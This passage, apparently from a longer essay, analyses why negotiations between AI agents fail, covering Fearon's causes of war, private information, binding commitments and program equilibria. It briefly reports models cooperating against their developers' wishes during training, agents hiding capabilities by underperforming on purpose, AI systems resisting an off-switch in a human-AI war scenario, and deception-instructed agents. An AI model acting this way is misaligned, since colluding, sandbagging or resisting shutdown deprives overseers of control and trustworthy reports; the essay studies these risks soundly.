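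Fearon argued that both sides in a war would have been better off with the same final settlement and no fighting, even when both wanted to fight and judged the likely gains to be worth the losses. Many scholars had thought that this willingness to fight often made war efficient. Fearon's argument assumes that both sides recognize that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ, that they can divide the prize finely, and that neither likes to gamble or enjoys fighting for its own sake.

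He set aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the losses, although he thought the second kind very important in practice. An AI agent can resemble the second kind, because its principal bears the losses from a failed negotiation. The first premise may therefore be true of the principals but not of the agents negotiating for them.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series of posts on conflict between AGIs, discusses agents with "conflict-prone preferences". A spiteful agent, for example, gives a negative weight to the other side's payoff. Fearon's $100 shows the effect. An agent with weight w prefers a share x to fighting if x + w(100 − x) is greater than 30 + 30w, so the smallest share it would accept is (30 − 70w)/(1 − w). If both sides have the same weight, the results are as follows:

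| Weight on the other side's dollars | Smallest share each side would accept | Width of the range of possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $10 | $80 |
| 0 | $30 | $40 |
| −1/2 | $43.33 | $13.33 |
| −1 | $50 | $0 |

With a weight of −1/2, the range is two thirds smaller. Deals still exist, but small misunderstandings are more likely to prevent them, which is why Clifton treats spite as aggravating other causes of conflict. With a weight of −1, there is no split that both agents prefer to fighting, so the first premise no longer applies. By the agents' own standards the fight is no longer a bargaining failure, although it still costs each principal $20.

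Other preferences can have similar effects. Agents that like risk are more willing to gamble on a fight. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers, and two such agents that prefer different settlements may never stop punishing each other. Clifton thinks it unlikely that conflict would leave an agent no worse off, but milder forms of these preferences could arise in training. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by harming its rivals even when this lowers its own score. Hammond and colleagues add that agents might pick up undesirable dispositions from human data.

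In the top row of the table, agents that give the other side a weight of 1/3 have twice as many deals to choose from as selfish ones, which should make failure rarer. But one of them might accept $10 on behalf of a principal who could have expected $30 from fighting. That deal is Pareto-efficient, but the principal would have been better off with no agreement.

### A short list of causes

Fearon asked what could stop rational parties from reaching a deal when there is a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. He found two convincing answers. The first is that each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Without that reason, the sides could simply ask each other and get honest answers. The second is that the sides may find such a deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

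Fearon considered a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, but found it less persuasive. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. But states can compensate the loser with money, land or concessions on other issues, or they can take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. He thought that when states fail to use such methods, the reason is usually political rather than something about the prize itself.

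Clifton extends this work to rational agents in general, defined as agents that maximize expected utility, meaning the average of their payoffs weighted by how likely they think each one is. The main text of the post gives three causes of costly conflict: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. An appendix adds three cases that Clifton considers less plausible or less important:

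| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent can't or won't disclose | A buyer walks away from a seller who is hiding a lower price |
| Inability to commit | Two traders each keep their parcel because neither can bind itself to send it |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers both keep going, each expecting the other to swerve |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomize | Two countries fight over a holy site because they can't draw lots for it |
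| Settling on an inefficient equilibrium | Two hunters both hunt hare |
| Fear of partners that punish cooperation | An agent defects in case its partner attacks cooperators and spares defectors |

The causes can overlap, as they do with the holy site. Even if the countries drew lots for it, the loser would have no reason to hand it over unless it had bound itself beforehand to accept the result.

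Clifton gives an informal argument that the list is complete. Suppose the agents are in equilibrium. If they have no private information, a 2010 theorem by Ehud Kalai and colleagues shows that agents who can make conditional commitments and randomize together can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack one of those abilities, which gives two of the causes in the table. If they do have private information, it can cause failure only if they are unable or unwilling to disclose it. If an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents end up in an inefficient one, they have failed in the same way as the hunters who both hunt hare.

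Suppose instead that the agents are not in equilibrium, because at least one has misjudged what another will do. They may all have been trying to reach an efficient equilibrium and failed. Otherwise, at least one of them chose a strategy that doesn't belong to any efficient equilibrium. If agents can make conditional commitments, the only reason Clifton finds for them to do this is fear that a partner will punish cooperation.

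The argument is persuasive for the ideal agents it describes. Agents that make mistakes can fail in other ways. The book traders in Project Swap, for example, often misjudged what their own principals wanted. The list is also short partly because its categories are broad. "Miscoordination" covers every case in which agents tried to reach a good outcome and failed, for whatever reason.

Knowing the causes of bargaining failure doesn't make individual failures predictable either. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many states have secrets and can't bind themselves to agreements, yet remain at peace. Gartzke compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. So more cooperative agents might make failures rarer even if no one could identify a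 particular failure they prevented.

Agents that can prove what they know would solve the problem of private information, agents that can make binding promises would solve the problem of commitment, and agents with good conventions would coordinate better. But Clifton warns that partial progress toward these abilities can backfire. Perfectly credible commitments might remove some causes of conflict, while a small increase in credibility might encourage agents to make more threats and carry them out. Better commitment abilities could also lead more agents to bind themselves to incompatible demands. The third premise may therefore hold only for large improvements in a capability.

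### Whether capable agents would avoid failure anyway

The main objection to the fourth premise is that bargaining failure wastes things agents want, so sufficiently intelligent agents will find a way to avoid it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Dafoe has used the name "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the related idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

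Software has some advantages that make this plausible. Clifton suggests that an AGI could let its counterpart inspect copies of it until the counterpart understood which commitments the AGI had made. Two AGIs that had agreed on a treaty could build a successor whose goal was to carry it out. An agent could also reveal its military strength if its opponent was bound not to misuse the information, and the two could then settle their dispute without fighting, by a lottery with the same odds of winning as a war.

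Existing agents also sometimes cooperate without being asked. Perrault and Wilder discuss recent security incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that reduced individual agents' chances of completing their own tasks. It isn't clear from the public evidence whether the agents cared about the group or expected to benefit themselves. OpenAI hardly wanted this kind of cooperation, but the incidents are evidence against assuming that agents won't cooperate unless trained to.

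Clifton gives three reasons why bargaining between capable agents might still fail. One is competitive pressure during the early development of AGI. An agent that stops to design a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals if the work is slow and difficult. Another is that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or foresee where their own reasoning will lead. They would then be little better than humans at avoiding war.

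The third reason would apply even to very advanced systems. An agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of the agent in many situations. Even then, they might be unable to verify that the information they received was genuine.

Clifton adds that perfect honesty and perfectly binding promises would not be enough to prevent miscoordination. Agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, as when two drivers in Chicken lock their steering wheels at the same moment. Conditional commitments could reduce this risk. For example, both agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their first demands clash.

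These replies show how capable agents could fail, but not how often they would. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this, and expects most disagreement about the value of its work to be about how likely and how large different conflicts are, rather than whether they are possible.

Baumann replies that good bargaining is "a distinct skill", which intelligence or success at other tasks doesn't automatically bring. Humans are intelligent, for example, but still fight wars. He adds that an agent that learns from rewards might not acquire the skill, because the gain from cheating a partner is immediate and easy to learn from, while the harm comes later and less directly, when the partner changes its behaviour in response. An agent can therefore become very good at its task and still settle into mutual defection. But Baumann also thinks that agents strongly motivated to reach agreements might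 work out good bargaining strategies during training. If so, developers might only need to instil the propensity, and the capability would follow.

Some evidence suggests that being good at a task and being good at working together are separate skills. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a study of AI agents that write software, found that agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload, an effect it calls the "curse of coordination". The agents were supposed to be on the same side, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain the result, which is evidence about miscoordination more than about bargaining. The gap may have changed since then, because coding agents have improved quickly during 2026.

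In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war are especially likely to operate between AI systems and humans. The argument concerns AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with ours, and can reason strategically. Each side would find it hard to estimate the other's strength, because an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. Humans might also be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI systems as tools. The uncertainty about strength would make bluffing more effective than usual.

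Commitments would also be difficult. If AI systems are growing stronger, humans have reason to fear that any bargain will later be renegotiated on worse terms, and therefore reason to act while they still have the advantage. Some possible compromises would themselves change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system in every later dispute, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

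Goldstein's last concern is that humans and AI systems might lack the shared reference points that help enemies limit a war. Human armies can spare each other's civilians or stop at a river because both sides have civilians and territory. An AI system might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Even if both sides preferred a limited war, they might not find a limit that both recognized.

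*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two main causes to human governments instead, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. This bargaining failure would happen among humans, before there was a highly capable AI system to help them avoid it.

Much of Goldstein's argument depends on how different humans and AI systems are, so it is weaker for negotiations between two AI agents, especially copies of the same model. Perrault and Wilder note that very similar agents may be able to predict each other well enough to coordinate with little communication. But when GPT Sol and GLM 5.3 were told that they were in a repeated evaluation that would score them on average credits, both became less cooperative, even though cooperating with copies of themselves should raise their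 scores. Only Claude Fable responded by favouring its own copies over other agents.

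## Private information and deals that are missed

In Fearon's example, the two parties could fight over $100, and each knows what a fight would cost the other. If one of them doesn't know this, they may fight even though both are rational and would rather settle.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would win a fight with probability 1/2. Fighting would cost A 10, so A expects 40 from it. It would cost B either 5 or 35. The two costs are equally likely, and only B knows which is the true one. A low-cost B expects 45 from fighting, and a high-cost B expects 15. A makes a single offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting. Only two offers are worth considering:

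| A's offer to B | If B's cost is low | If B's cost is high | A's average payoff | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | B accepts, A gets 55 | B accepts, A gets 55 | 55 | 100 |
| 15 | B fights, A gets 40 | B accepts, A gets 85 | 62.5 | 92.5 |

If A cares only about its own average payoff, it will offer 15. Half the cases then end in a fight that destroys 15, so the average loss is 7.5. Each fight is a bargaining failure, because both sides would have preferred an even split to fighting.

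Offering 15 is rational for A if A thinks B's cost is high with a probability h above 1/3, because the offer then gives A an average of 40 + 45h, which is more than 55. Fearon proved more generally that when a state is unsure what a war would cost its opponent, and its own costs are not too large, its best demand usually carries some risk of war.

### Why B stays silent

If B truthfully disclosed its cost, A would offer 45 to a low-cost B and 15 to a high-cost B. Nobody would fight, and the joint payoff would always be 100. But a low-cost B would get 45, the same as it gets from fighting, and a high-cost B would still get 15. A's average would rise from 62.5 to 70, so A would collect the whole gain. B therefore has no reason to disclose its cost, even if it can.

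A high-cost B also has a reason to lie, because it would get 45 instead of 15 if A believed its cost was low. Both kinds of B would claim to have a low cost, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon showed that when announcements are free, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless A chooses its demands at random.

Disclosure can even hurt B. If A had put the chance of a high cost at only one in four, it would have offered B 45 whatever its cost, and B would not have fought. Disclosure would then only have moved 30 from a high-cost B to A.

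Fearon found the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it was. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

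Secrets about strength can have similar effects. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence, but if it had announced how good its army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

A state can make a warning more believable by backing it with a burdensome action, such as mobilizing troops. But the action is informative only if a less determined state might not take it. Actions that create a real risk of war easily meet this condition, so a state may choose to run that risk to be believed.

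Letting B make the offer would prevent the fights in the example without any disclosure. Whatever its own cost of fighting, B would offer A 40 and keep 60, and A would accept. This works because A knows its own expected payoff from fighting. It might not work if B's private information were about its strength, which also affects A's chances of winning.

The other way to stop the fights is to make A more altruistic, so that it gives B's payoff a weight of w. A then prefers the safe offer when 55 + 45w > 62.5 + 30w, or w > 1/2. This removes the waste, but A's principal now averages 55 instead of 62.5.

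### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

In many sales, only the seller knows the lowest price it would accept, and only the buyer knows the highest price it would pay. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee every sale that would benefit both sides.

Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each trader knows their own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random draw from some interval. The draw has a positive probability density throughout that interval, and the two intervals overlap. Both traders are risk neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they end up with the object. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

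- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each trader, knowing their own valuation, expects to do at least as well as by staying away.
- Each trader's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither would gain by misreporting.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidizes it.

The theorem applies to haggling, auctions and every other procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both traders for their valuations in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. Neither trader could gain by lying to the mediator, because their original strategy was already a best response. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to check only procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

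Suppose a mediator charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. A trader's own report no longer affects the price they face, so both can safely be honest. But the mediator must subsidize every sale by the difference between value and cost. If the value and the cost are both drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected subsidy is 1/6, the entire expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

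Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales must fail. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied an auction in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. They trade only if the buyer's price is higher, and they do so at the average of the two prices. With uniform valuations, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

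Let d be the amount by which value exceeds cost. For positive d its density is 1 − d, so the possible gains average ∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6. The auction captures only the part of this integral from 1/4 upwards, which is 9/64. That is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. The traders miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the smallest gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for these valuations, no equilibrium of any unsubsidized procedure has higher average gains. The same auction also has a much worse equilibrium, in which they never trade because the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0, and neither can gain by changing alone.

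### What honest agents could gain, and lose

The theorem assumes traders who misreport when it pays. Two agents that always named their true valuations would trade whenever v exceeded c and capture all the gains. But against an honest seller, a buyer does best by bidding two thirds of its value:

| Agents in the auction | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
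| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Honest seller, strategic buyer | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Both strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

Joint welfare is higher with one honest agent than with two strategic agents. But the honest seller gets only about half of what a strategic seller gets in the last row, so a principal has little reason to deploy an honest agent unless the buyer's agent is honest too.

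The losses from private information also vary with the setting. In the uniform example, a fixed price of 0.5 captures 75% of the possible gains. Each trader only has to accept or reject that price, and neither can gain by lying. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

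Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Suppose the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. Trading at a price of 2 if both agree is then efficient, and neither has a reason to lie. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) dropped the assumption about the value of a dollar and found that efficient trade is then usually possible, as long as the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

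### When silence reveals the secret

The traders discussed so far could claim anything, but sometimes an agent can prove its claims, for example with audited accounts. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed how this ability alone can lead agents to reveal their private information.

Suppose used bikes are worth anything from $0 to $100, only the seller knows each bike's value, and every seller can show a free inspection certificate. If nobody showed one, buyers would pay the average value, $50. Sellers with bikes worth more than $50 would then show their certificates. Buyers would conclude that the other bikes were worth $25 on average, so sellers with bikes worth more than $25 would show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume that any bike without a certificate is worthless.

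It works because in any group of silent sellers, someone strictly gains by disclosing. In the dispute between A and B, nobody strictly gains, because a low-cost B, which would be the one to prove its cost, gets 45 whether it settles or fights. In one equilibrium, a low-cost B provides proof and A treats silence as a sign of a high cost. In another, B never provides proof and half the cases end in a fight.

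In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) analysed a broad class of such situations, in which the informed party never strictly gains by revealing everything because the other party sets the terms. They found equilibria with full disclosure, no disclosure and many kinds of partial disclosure.

Partial disclosure can help both sides. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a seller with no costs names a price. Without disclosure, the seller charges 0.5 and half of all buyers don't buy. If buyers instead prove only which range their value is in (0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.125 to 0.25 and so on), the seller does best by charging the bottom of each range, so every buyer buys. The buyer's average gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and the seller's from 1/4 to 1/3. Buyers have no reason to disclose less if the seller assumes the highest value that vaguer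 evidence allows.

The option to disclose their risk can also leave insurance customers worse off, as it does in some equilibria of the market that Ali and colleagues model. They connect this concern to a 2008 American law that stops health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests.

Unravelling can also fail because disclosure is costly, the listener is naive, or the listener can't tell whether a silent party has any evidence to show. It may also fail for AI agents that can prove they are strong but not that they are weak. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models such agents, which can hide a capability, for instance by underperforming on purpose, but can't fake one they lack. A low-cost B might still be able to prove its cost if the savings come from equipment it can demonstrate. But a buyer's agent couldn't prove that its principal can't afford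 more than $55, because an agent with a bigger budget could hide the rest.

### Conditional disclosure

Evidence may also expose something its owner needs to keep secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also discover its weak point.

In the dispute between A and B, suppose inspectors would learn B's cost and the location of B's weak point. If A attacked there, A would gain 5 and B would lose 10. A would not attack without knowing the location, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If a low-cost B admitted the inspectors, it would get a settlement of 45 and then lose 10 in the attack, leaving it with 35. It does better by keeping them out and fighting, which gives it 45.

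In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that unravelling would solve the problem if the country had no weak point or could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. Under their payoffs, however, a strong country would then do as well by disclosing as by fighting, so, like the low-cost B, it would have nothing to gain or lose by disclosing.

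Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. B would reveal its information only if A were already bound to offer certain terms and not to exploit the weak point. In the formal model, each party delegates its decisions to a device, which can examine the other parties' devices before choosing whether to disclose its owner's information and how to act. Disclosure is verifiable, so a device can withhold information but can't falsify it.

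Suppose A and B choose devices that aim for a settlement of 47.5 for A and 52.5 for B if B's cost is low, and 85 for A and 15 for B if it is high. When both sides have chosen these devices, B's device discloses B's cost and both carry out the settlement. If A has chosen a different device, B's device discloses nothing and fights, leaving A with 40. If B has chosen a different device, A's device offers B nothing, so B does best by fighting, which gives it 45 if its cost is low and 15 if it is high. Neither side can gain by switching, so the devices are in equilibrium and there are no fights. A's average payoff rises from 62.5 to 66.25, and a low-cost B gets 7.5 more than it would from fighting.

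DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this works in general. Some set of devices produces a given feasible outcome in equilibrium if that outcome gives each party, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it and withheld their own information. As in the example, the devices in the proof disclose private information to matching devices, act on the information they receive, and punish any party whose device is different. A party that switches devices gets no more than its punishment payoff, so it has no reason to switch.

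The result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that traders can misreport their valuations. Here, the devices can't send false reports, so the settlement doesn't have to reward honest ones.

The theorem shows that efficient equilibria exist, but not that every player gains from the devices in each one. The devices could instead split the savings from peace equally, giving A 47.5 when B's cost is low and 62.5 when it is high. This is also an equilibrium, because A would get only 40 by refusing. But A would average 55, less than the 62.5 it gets when nobody has a device.

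Conditional disclosure can help even when there is no weak point to hide. The earlier version of the paper describes two firms that bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm knows only its own valuation s, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium neither discloses, each bids s²/2, and each expects to gain s²/2. If they could compare valuations and let the firm with the higher one win with a token bid, each would expect almost s², nearly twice as much. Without proof, the firm with the lower valuation would exaggerate. Anyone collecting the bids would lose most of that income.

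Devices that recognize only one exact partner are fragile, because they would punish a partner that behaved identically but had slightly different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates the other party's program and cooperates if that program would disclose its information and keep to the settlement. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε each cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes them do this at the same time. A party that cheats can therefore sometimes gain, but by no more than (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

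### Checking another agent's code

This works only if an agent knows that the code it inspects will govern the other agent's behaviour. Otherwise, A could show B a program that would carry out A's promises and then run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognize this obstacle and add that code may contain private information, so an agent that shares its code first could reveal that information before receiving anything in return.

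One proposal is to keep an agent's strategy and its private information in separate modules, so that it can reveal one without the other. Another is for agents to send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. The box would protect secrets, but it would not prove that the copies were genuine. Even a genuine copy would not be enough if a principal could replace the agent afterwards.

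DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that no AI system or human institution had the transparency and commitment abilities their model requires. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) addresses part of the problem by defining a way to prove that an output came from a valid run of a particular agent. Honest runs pass the check, and forging a proof is infeasible. In the strictest version, the proof reveals nothing else about the run. B could use such a proof to confirm that an offer came from the agent A claimed to be using. B would still have to predict what that agent would do next, and the proof alone would not show that anything A's principal had told the agent in private was true.

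*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) addresses the fear that the other side will exploit what it learns. In its model, a seller's agent predicts how much a buyer will pay and can choose not to take full advantage of that prediction. Verifiable evidence can show that this restraint is real and not just promised, but only within a clearly defined boundary. The boundary would matter to B as well, because proof that A's negotiating agent will not use the location of the weak point gives B little protection if A can pass the location to another system.

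Language-model agents can already bargain without any such proof. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), buyers' and sellers' agents exchange messages about an item, and each has a private limit on the price it should accept. The experimenters vary which agents know the other's limit, and a judge assesses the agents' honesty and credulity. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses a similar design. In one version, only one agent receives extra information, and its partner is not told. Neither design examines what agents can prove.

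Even an agent that could prove everything it said would have to decide what its principal would want it to reveal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that negotiate for users who have sensitive facts to protect, and it counts disclosing those facts as a loss. It also shows that an agent can reach an agreement without representing its user faithfully.

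## Commitments that secure agreements and commitments that wreck them

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices for sharing secrets work only because each can bind its owner to a settlement. Binding promises also help when there are no secrets. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trader who promises to send a parcel if and only if the other trader does gives that trader a reason to send one.

Repeated dealings can have the same effect without a binding promise. If each trader permanently stops cooperating once the other cheats, neither gains by cheating as long as the probability of another swap is at least 1/3. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The same threshold applies to the discount factor, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next swap is worth to a trader now.

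Permanent punishment is harsh, because a single lost parcel can end cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is gentler. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last action. A trader who cheats a tit-for-tat partner once and then makes amends gets 1.5 and −0.5 in two successive swaps instead of 1 and 1. The trader gains 0.5 now but loses 1.5 in the next swap, so the threshold is again 1/3. Dafoe and colleagues add that tit-for-tat is clear, so a partner can easily see that cooperating is in its interest.

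Traders who will deal only once can't rely on repetition to secure an agreement, and conditional promises from both may not secure one either. If each promises to send a parcel if and only if the other does, both keep their promises whether both send or neither does. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that reasoning about what the other would do can't select one of these outcomes.

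### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a setting in which two players can make such promises precisely. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the programs cooperate and each player gets 1. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played once. The program also avoids the puzzle about mutual promises, because it compares the text of the two programs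 and doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable in the other program makes it defect. To cooperate, two companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, including the programming language.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues later developed a version called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every proof up to a fixed length and cooperates only if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

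Two copies of DUPOC will cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. This is less obvious, since each copy seems to need a proof about a program that is itself waiting for a proof. The explanation relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true provided that it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both copies cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate, and both searches succeed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts results of this kind into a form that a computer can check.

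Proofs about a rival's program are much harder to find. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

Running the other program is often easier than proving something about it. A program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 simulates its opponent and copies the result, except that with a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating. This exception prevents endless simulation, as it does in DiGiovanni and Clifton's program. Two of Oesterheld's programs always cooperate with each other, because every chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. If ε is 10%, this takes nine simulations on average.

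Suppose one trader submits Oesterheld's program and the other submits a program that sends a parcel with probability q. The first trader then sends with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the second trader's average payoff is 1.5[ε + (1 − ε)q] − 0.5q. This rises with q if 1 − ε is above 1/3. The threshold is the same as for the repeated game because each simulation acts like an earlier round, which occurs with probability 1 − ε. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains this correspondence and why the method fails with three players. In its example, a program simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε, so every simulation leads to 2 − 2ε more on average. With ε at 10%, that is 1.8, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

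Programs of different designs can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and a proof-based one form a cooperative equilibrium. Two developers therefore don't have to choose the same method or write identical programs.

All these programs read their opponent's full code, which a company may not want to publish. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

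### Language models as readers and writers of commitments

Language models offer another way to predict what a program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right about 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and about 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

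This may be accurate enough for conditional cooperation. Suppose an agent sends a parcel only if it judges that the other agent follows the same rule, and its judgement is correct with probability a. Two such agents each get an average payoff of a. An agent that always keeps its parcel averages 1.5(1 − a) against one of them, because it receives a parcel only when its partner misjudges it. Following the rule is better if a is above 0.6. At 0.88, following the rule yields 0.88 and always keeping the parcel yields 0.18. But nobody had written the 239 programs to fool a language model, and a trader who hoped to cheat would have a reason to write one that did.

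Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. After every match of ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match. After that they relied mainly on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. The agents could have made commitments that depended on each other's code, but repetition was available and easier to use, so the experiment gives little indication of how they would behave in a single round.

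The instructions also mattered. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told all the agents to maximize their payoffs, but they also told some not to deceive anyone, told others to deceive where it helped, and gave the rest no instruction about deception. They then used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents with no instruction about deception displaced both other types.

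Glass replaced the programs with strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player either split a sum equally or kept all of it, and Claude Opus 4.6 made that choice based on both players' strategies. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share if and only if the other player would share in return. The two that ignored the other player's strategy, always sharing and always taking, came last.

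Cooperation required little sacrifice under this scoring, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. The players also couldn't lie about their strategies, because the same text that others read governed each player's decisions. An agent that publishes a promise in plain English usually offers no guarantee that the promise governs its decisions.

### What the commitment folk theorem leaves open

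Clifton's list of the causes of conflict relies on a folk theorem that Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved in 2010. Under this theorem, if players can make conditional commitments, share a random draw and have no private information, then every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself has an equilibrium that produces it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trader can guarantee 0 by keeping the parcel. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, which gives each trader 1, but it also covers much less equal outcomes. Suppose a random draw determines who sends, with a 40% chance that both traders do and a 60% chance that only the first does. The first trader then averages 0.1 and the second 1.3. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, and it is an equilibrium if each trader's device follows the draw only when the other's does and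 otherwise keeps the parcel, because a trader who refused the arrangement would get 0.

Inefficient equilibria also remain. Duclaux and colleagues note that if both traders submit programs that always defect, neither gains by submitting a different one. In Chicken, the theorem doesn't rule out any efficient outcome, because a driver can guarantee 0.5 by swerving and every efficient outcome gives each driver at least that much.

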